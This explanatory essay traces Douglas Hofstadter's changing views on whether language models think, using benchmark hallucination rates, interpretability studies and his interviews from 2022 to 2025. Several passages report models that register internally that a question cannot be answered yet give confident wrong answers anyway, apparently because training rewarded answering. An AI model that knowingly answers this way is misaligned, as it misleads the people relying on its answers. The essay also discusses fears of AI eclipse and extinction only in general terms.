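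The reasoning often contained doubts that didn't make it into the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable, but fail to decline the unsolvable ones. If so, these models' straight answers are poor evidence that they missed the flaw, which is the weakness in Hofstadter's inference about GPT-3.

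Kirichenko and colleagues also gave the models instructions describing when not to answer. The models then abstained more often, without wrongly refusing many more questions. This repeats rictic's result with newer models and far more questions. The researchers doubt that such instructions fix the underlying problem, which they suspect comes from training rewards that favour confident answers.

### How often models guess

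Hofstadter's other complaint was that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. A test of ordinary facts comes closer to measuring this than a nonsense question does, because the model should know whether it knows. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* uses questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, all of which have real answers. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals:

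hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partial + not attempted)

In autumn 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort had a rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of any model, 4%. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, a 59% rate means that it gives about 24 wrong answers to the remaining 40 and declines or only partly answers the other 16. At a 4% rate, it gives one or two wrong answers.

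The rate must be read alongside accuracy, because a model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%. GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions it answered correctly, so its problem was not a lack of knowledge. Claude Fable 5.1 shows the same combination. It got 68% right, but its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) was 46, so it got about 22% wrong, or roughly seven in ten of the questions it failed to get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, despite lower accuracy, because it guessed on only 11%.

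Guessing has become less common in at least one line of models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 9 September that the rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, so GPT-6.2 Astra's later rate of 59% does not necessarily mean that OpenAI's models got worse.

Models seem to gain little from having seen Artificial Analysis's questions in training. It has published some of the questions and kept others private, and across 86 models the average net scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points. This is only weak evidence that the same holds for Hofstadter's nine questions, because people have discussed those for years, often with the right replies printed beside them.

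### A default refusal

Some of the guessing may come from a mechanism that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) breaks the model's activity down into "features", patterns that correspond to recognizable ideas, and traces how some features strengthen or suppress others. One group of features, active by default whenever a user asked a question, pushed the model towards saying it couldn't answer. A familiar name activated other features that suppressed this group, allowing the model to answer.

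The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. The researchers then activated the features for a known name while the model was processing the question about Batkin, and it answered that he played chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the features changed the answer.

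Such a mechanism can fail because a model may recognize a name without knowing the answer. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he had not written. His name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the refusal.

The same mechanism might explain why models answer nonsense questions, though Lindsey and colleagues studied only questions about people and their work and did not test impossible combinations of familiar things. The Golden Gate Bridge, Egypt and every term in the question about invoices and profits are familiar, so they might switch off a refusal that an unknown word would have left on. The mechanism cannot explain the answers of the original GPT-3 of 2020, which was not tuned to act as an assistant and would have had little reason to refuse by default.

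### Can a model report its own states?

Hofstadter's condition for consciousness was self-knowledge, which takes more than declining to answer a nonsense question. Self-knowledge is hard to test for because a language model is trained on many human descriptions of inner life and can imitate them whether or not they match anything inside it.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether a Claude model could notice and identify a concept that he had injected into its internal activity. He recorded the pattern of activity that the concept produced in the model, then added that pattern during an unrelated conversation. He told the model that he might be injecting a thought, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. Because he knew which concept he had injected, he could check the answer.

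Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time when it was injected at the most favourable strength and place. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none, so it wasn't just answering yes every time. In the successful cases, it reported detecting something before the concept had appeared in its text, so it could not have worked this out by rereading its own output.

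This is evidence that a model's report can depend on its internal state. But the ability is narrow and unreliable, since the model missed most of the injections even under the best conditions, and Lindsey doesn't take the result to show that Claude is conscious. Noticing a planted concept also falls far short of knowing one's own strengths and weaknesses. The guessing rates are more relevant to that kind of self-knowledge, though a model may well detect that it lacks an answer and guess anyway, because its training rewarded answers.

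## Hofstadter's statements of fear, 2023 to 2025

A year after the essay, Hofstadter no longer thought that a chatbot's sentences had only absorbed text behind them. He explained why to Amy Jo Kim in *Doug Hofstadter*, an episode of her podcast from 29 June 2023. In the second half, he described a fear of AI that was on his mind "practically all the time" and had depressed him more than anything else had in years.

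### From meaning to consciousness

In the mid-1960s Hofstadter wrote a program that produced sentences by taking random paths through a network of grammar rules and filling the slots with random words. Some of the sentences were funny, and some sounded fairly meaningful. He wondered what his own sentences had that these lacked. He concluded that symbols have meaning when they track things in the real world, consistently and over a long time, and his program's words tracked nothing.

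He told Kim that today's systems do a great deal of this tracking, so he had to start assigning meaning to their symbols. He reasoned that meaning implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking implies "some degree of consciousness". He called this a slippery slope and said that nobody knows how far down it the systems have gone. He called the opposite view, that everything a chatbot produces is meaningless, "misleading and misled".

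He still reported a recent blunder, in which ChatGPT offered a proof that every number of the form 3n+1, where n is a whole number, is odd. In fact, 3n+1 is even whenever n is odd. For example, if n is 1, the number is 4. In 2022 he had treated nine answers of roughly this quality as proof that GPT-3 had no concepts. Now he mentioned one in passing and said that such nonsense was getting rarer and that much of the output made sense. This is a fairer way to judge a system because it counts the successes too.

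The last step of the argument is a bigger change. In The Economist, Hofstadter had allowed that future networks might form flexible concepts and still not be conscious, because consciousness also required self-knowledge. He told Kim that thinking brings some consciousness with it, but didn't explain whether he still required self-knowledge. He may have kept that requirement for a full "I", which he discussed separately. He said he has no sense that anyone is there when a drugstore's automated phone line says "gotcha", but with ChatGPT and GPT-4 it feels as if there is something more.

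The first step is also questionable. A thermometer tracks the temperature more reliably than a chatbot tracks anything, and few people would say it has ideas. Hofstadter needs to say how much tracking, and what kind, is enough. Otherwise, the argument shows only that chatbots are somewhere on the slope, and a thermometer may be too.

### Thinking without loops

The design of these systems surprised Hofstadter as much as their answers did. A language model is a feed-forward network. To predict the next piece of text, it passes numbers through its layers in order, without returning any to an earlier layer. Hofstadter had spent his career on the idea that a mind depends on loops. He said he would never have expected deep thinking from neurons that fire in only one direction, and that his surprise "just shows that I'm naive".

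The usual reply is that a single pass is only part of the process. Although the network has no internal loop, the procedure as a whole does, because the network runs again each time a new piece is added to the text. An answer 500 pieces long takes 500 passes, and each pass can use everything written so far, much as a person works from notes.

How well this answers Hofstadter depends on how much information the loop carries. Each pass produces probabilities for thousands of possible next pieces of text, but the software keeps only one piece, which carries far less information than the connections inside a brain. However, the network can also use the internal results it stored for earlier pieces, which can run to gigabytes, although it never revises them. The brain's richer loops may be essential to thought, or they may matter mainly for learning, which in a language model happens beforehand.

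The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, calls the repeated passes "just dynamical feedback", not self-reference. Like many readers, he had taken from *Gödel, Escher, Bach* the idea that self-reference was the secret of intelligence. He now thinks the success of language models has refuted that idea, because nobody had to build self-reference into them. They learned to talk about themselves through the same training that taught them to talk about other subjects, such as plate tectonics.

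Aaronson concedes that a strange loop might emerge in such a system without anyone engineering it, and that self-reference may have something to do with consciousness. Hofstadter's strange loop is a system's representation of itself, which a network could in principle learn from text. The success of feed-forward networks is therefore strong evidence against his expectations of how people would build AI, but much weaker evidence against his account of what an "I" is.

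### Eclipse and extinction

Hofstadter's fear began with how fast AI systems worked and how much they knew. GPT-4 might do in a second what took him an hour, and it knew vastly more than he did. He said that such systems were very soon going to be more intelligent than people, then softened this to "may very well be". In his view, humanity would then have handed the baton to its successors. He could accept that if it took hundreds of years, but he saw it happening in a few. When people asked how soon, part of him said five years, part said twenty, and part had no idea.

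Hofstadter treated this eclipse as nearly certain. He was less sure that the new systems would destroy us, but called it "certainly conceivable". Even if they didn't, he expected them to become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. When Kim asked what in history had frightened clever people in the same way, he said "Fire", and added that we may already have set the forest alight.

Some of Hofstadter's fear has little to do with danger, since even a harmless AI could prompt it. He said that the machines made him feel diminished and that perhaps people deserved to be eclipsed, because they forget things, confuse things and contradict themselves all the time. He did not describe how an AI might take control of anything or why it would want to, so the interview adds little to the case that AI could cause human extinction. It is better evidence of how far the systems had exceeded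 what one well-informed person thought possible.

### What he told David Brooks

New York Times columnist David Brooks heard the interview and called Hofstadter. In Brooks's column of 13 July 2023, Hofstadter says that ChatGPT is "scaring the daylights out of me" and that he can hardly find any peace.

Hofstadter gave Brooks a more specific reason than he had given Kim. He has long held that intelligence is the ability to find the essence of a situation, which people mostly do by analogy. Suppose Brooks learns that you skipped his column and says he never wanted you to read it. Calling this "sour grapes" captures what matters about the situation and leaves out nearly everything else. Hofstadter said that AI could not do this reliably two years earlier but now did it all the time, and he asked how anyone could then say that it lacked understanding. He also said that consciousness comes in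 degrees, increasing from bees to dogs to infants to adults, and that machines were reaching the point where people would have to grant them some.

Brooks objected that chatbots borrow human thought. He argued that people build a model of the world from babyhood through love, loss and failure, and put some of the resulting wisdom into words, which the machine recombines without having lived through any of it. Hofstadter himself had said something similar about GPT-3 a year before.

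Brooks is right about where the ability came from, but Hofstadter was asking what the system could do, and a borrowed ability can still be real. People also borrow most of what they know. The objection is stronger against the claim about consciousness, if being conscious depends on having had experiences. Brooks admitted that he believed his own view "a lot less fervently" than he had the week before. His confidence had returned a year later, when he wrote in *Many People Fear A.I. They Shouldn't* (Brooks, 2024) that the AI "mind" lacks consciousness, understanding and self-awareness.

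### Three essays in The Atlantic

Hofstadter published three essays in The Atlantic in the same few weeks, and someone who read only those might have concluded that he had not changed his mind.

In the first, *Generative AI Should Not Replace Thinking at My University*, published on 22 June, Hofstadter (2023) attacks an email in which Indiana University encouraged its staff to draft syllabuses and messages with chatbots. He calls chatbots a "grave menace" to culture and society. Friends had sent him two ChatGPT "proofs" of Fermat's last theorem, both with errors he considered middle-school level. As far as he could tell, these systems had not understood anything they had ingested in the way an intelligent person would.

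The second essay, of 8 July, is about GPT-4's imitation of Hofstadter. A reader, Sami Al-Suwailem, had asked GPT-4 to explain in the first person why Hofstadter wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (Hofstadter, 2023). GPT-4 produced a page about a young student's fascination with the deep connections between seemingly unrelated fields. In fact, Hofstadter had written a dialogue for the book and, on a whim, typed "fugue" at the top, though it wasn't much like one. That made him wonder whether he could write dialogues in the form of a fugue, which is how Bach came into a book about Gödel. In passages quoted in *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023), he says that GPT-4's version has "zero authenticity" and that he finds such models "repellent and threatening to humanity".

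The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) reports that in this essay he argues people will come to trust systems that have never experienced anything outside text, and that if enough people do, it will undermine the idea of truth on which society rests. The danger here is that machines are worse than they sound, while he spoke to Kim about machines that are better than us. Both dangers could be real, and a fluent system that is usually right may be the most misleading kind when it is wrong.

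The third essay, *Learn a Foreign Language Before It's Too Late* in *The Atlantic*, opens with the fear that a runaway intelligence explosion will leave humanity far behind. Most of it is a lament for language learning. Hofstadter had spent hours writing condolences in Italian to the family of a dead friend, and he compares having a machine translate such a letter to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter. At the end, he says the translating machines have "no inner life of their own".

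Gwern found the contrast so stark that he briefly wondered whether the interview was a deepfake. Some of the contrast disappears on a closer reading. In the essays, Hofstadter mostly objects to what people do with chatbots, and one can object to a machine ghostwriting condolences however clever it is. His remark about understanding also leaves open that a system might understand in a different way from a person. But "no inner life" is hard to reconcile with the "some degree of consciousness" he granted similar systems that same summer. He seems to have held both views, and to have expressed one or the other depending on whether he was thinking about the future or reading chatbots' prose.

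### An old fear

Many people first learned of Hofstadter's alarm in 2023, but he had been frightened long before. His fear began with a wrong prediction in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, that any program able to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent and would not play only chess. One of his reasons came from Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion, who had argued that experts win by recognizing kinds of position, while programs only search through moves. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through moves.

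Hofstadter at first took this calmly. He wrote that Deep Blue had shown chess to be more mechanical than people had realized, just as calculators had done with arithmetic. But he did not expect full human intelligence to come out of something much simpler in design than a brain.

Music disturbed him more. The composer David Cope had written a program, EMI (Experiments in Musical Intelligence), that composed in the style of dead composers. Hofstadter played one of its Chopin mazurkas on his piano and was deeply troubled that it sounded like coherent music. At the Eastman School of Music, he had a pianist play a little-known Chopin mazurka and one by EMI, and asked the audience which was which. Many of the faculty guessed wrong, and one listener later described the EMI piece as clearly the genuine Chopin. The test showed that experts could be confident and wrong about whether a human had composed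 a piece, though a single pair of pieces doesn't show that EMI composed as well as Chopin.

In May 2014 Hofstadter spoke to about 20 engineers at Google. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who would write the companion piece to Hofstadter's Economist essay eight years later, had organized the meeting. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who had written her doctoral thesis under Hofstadter, attended and describes the meeting in her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019). Hofstadter told the room, "I am terrified. Terrified." He admitted he had been "dead wrong" about chess. He was very sceptical of the forecasts of Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to improve themselves past human intelligence, but he feared that Kurzweil might be wrong only about the timescale. He didn't want his children to be "left in the dust", a phrase he used again in 2023 about the human race.

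The engineers were puzzled, and Mitchell says she was too until she interviewed Hofstadter afterwards. She concluded that he was afraid intelligence would turn out to be easy, a "bag of tricks" that anyone could mechanize. He told her that if a small chip could trivialize a mind like Chopin's, it would destroy his sense of what humanity is about. This fear may have led him to welcome GPT-3's silly answers in 2022 more than he should have, though that is only a guess.

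Gwern thinks Hofstadter had been saying such things in private for at least a decade while dismissing the same technology in public, until ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his public stance. The 2014 meeting supports this, but "private" is too strong. Hofstadter had organized symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000, and Mitchell's book had been out for three years when the Economist essay appeared. In 2014 he feared something he doubted would happen soon, but by 2023 he believed that it was happening and that existing systems were already thinking.

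### Why Mitchell was less alarmed

Mitchell has worked on AI and human thought for about four decades, according to *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026). She had heard Hofstadter's worries from him directly for much of that time, but they did not persuade her. In 2014 she thought that AI would not reach general human intelligence within a century, let alone within the 30 years that several of the engineers expected.

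In a November 2022 podcast, she explained that Kurzweil had reasoned from the exponential growth of computer hardware. She saw no way to reproduce intelligence soon, because neither software nor our understanding of how intelligence works in living things improves at the same rate. Her point about software was a good objection to Kurzweil. Her point about understanding assumed that engineers would have to understand intelligence before they could build it, but the builders of language models largely skipped that step by training ever larger networks on ever more text. The possibility of skipping it is close to what had frightened Hofstadter in 2014.

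She later argued for caution because the results are so uneven. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a school problem in which a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, five of them a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, whatever the size of those five. In 2025 Apple researchers reported that every model they had tested did substantially worse when such irrelevant details were added to problems. You can usually assume that a person who solves a problem without the extra detail can also solve it with the detail, but you can't assume this of AI.

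Hofstadter had noticed the same unevenness in the "proof" about 3n+1. He gave more weight to how fast the errors were disappearing, while Mitchell was more concerned that nobody could predict where the next one would appear. His emphasis has been a better guide to what AI would soon be able to do, but hers still helps anyone deciding whether to rely on a particular answer.

### Still frightened in 2025

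Two years after the column, the science writer John Horgan asked Hofstadter by email whether ChatGPT still scared him (*Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, 2025). Hofstadter said that it did, and so did all the rest of AI. He compared humanity to a driver who enters a fog bank and, as the fog thickens, presses harder on the accelerator for fun. He thought an explosion of intelligence "very possible" but gave no time frame. He also described an essay from around 1993 on whether our artificial successors would count as "us", and said he had kept moving the year in its title closer to the present.

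| When | What he said | How far off |
|---|---|---|
| About 1993 | "Who will be we, in 2493?" | 500 years |
| A few years later | Changed the year to 2093 | About 100 years |
| June 2022 | A strange loop in a machine is at least decades away | 20 years or more |
| June 2023 | Human beings will be eclipsed soon | 5 years, 20 years or no idea |
| June 2025 | Wonders about changing the year to 2033 | 8 years |

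The rows don't all describe the same event, and the years in the title were never exact forecasts, but the direction is clear.

Counted from the June 2023 interview, Hofstadter's range of five to twenty years runs from 2028 to 2043. On 1 September 2026, Aaronson wrote that AI systems now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge. That falls short of the eclipse Hofstadter described, but his five-year estimate no longer looks alarmist.

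### The letter to a reader

Less than three weeks after the Horgan interview, Hofstadter appeared to be sceptical again. In *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a letter that Hofstadter had recently written to someone who believed that language models were becoming conscious. Mind Matters' *Computer scientist responds to claims that chatbots are conscious* dates Marcus's post to 9 July 2025.

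Hofstadter had received dozens of such emails in a year or two, full of passages that language models had written about their own awakening and that treated recursion as a holy grail. One included the equation "Trust x Recognition = Alignment", and he asked what multiplying trust by recognition could mean. He found nothing in the passages that resembled genuine thinking, only echoes of the science fiction in the training text. He warned his correspondent about the Eliza effect (named after a simple 1960s chatbot), people's tendency to see a mind behind a program's words. He wrote that being an "I" is about experiences in the physical world, such as suffering, joy, curiosity and the fear of death.

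Hofstadter's letter does not conflict with the fear he had described to Horgan. He does not say in it that AI is weak or safe, and a machine without any inner life could still outdo people at everything. One reader who commented on Marcus's post was relieved after being unsettled by the Brooks column, but Hofstadter takes back less in the letter than that reader hoped.

The letter is harder to reconcile with what he told Kim. His 2023 test for meaning partly reconciles them. Under that test, words have meaning if they track something, and "Trust x Recognition" tracks nothing, so a model could write empty passages about its own soul and meaningful ones about chemistry. But in the letter he also asks for experience in the physical world, which his argument to Kim did not require. This requirement can be read in two ways. If he means that any consciousness requires such experience, then no system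 trained only on text can have even "some degree" of consciousness, and he has changed his mind again. If he means that only a full "I" requires it, the two statements are compatible.

The passages are poor evidence either way. The people who sent them had often talked with a model at length about consciousness and recursion, and a model tends to continue such a conversation in the same vein. Hofstadter's nine questions had a similar weakness, which mattered more in 2022 because he was using them to support his own claim about what lay behind a model's words. In 2025 he only had to show that his correspondents' evidence didn't support their claim, and he showed this.

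Hofstadter was disappointed and frightened when James Somers spoke to him in November 2025 for The New Yorker's *The case for AI thinking* (2025). Somers had wondered whether he would be excited that researchers might have found the mechanical account of thinking he had once looked for. Hofstadter said that current AI research "confirms a lot of my ideas" but takes away from the beauty of what humanity is. He said that when he was young he had wanted above all to understand the mechanisms of creativity, but now he wanted them to stay a mystery.
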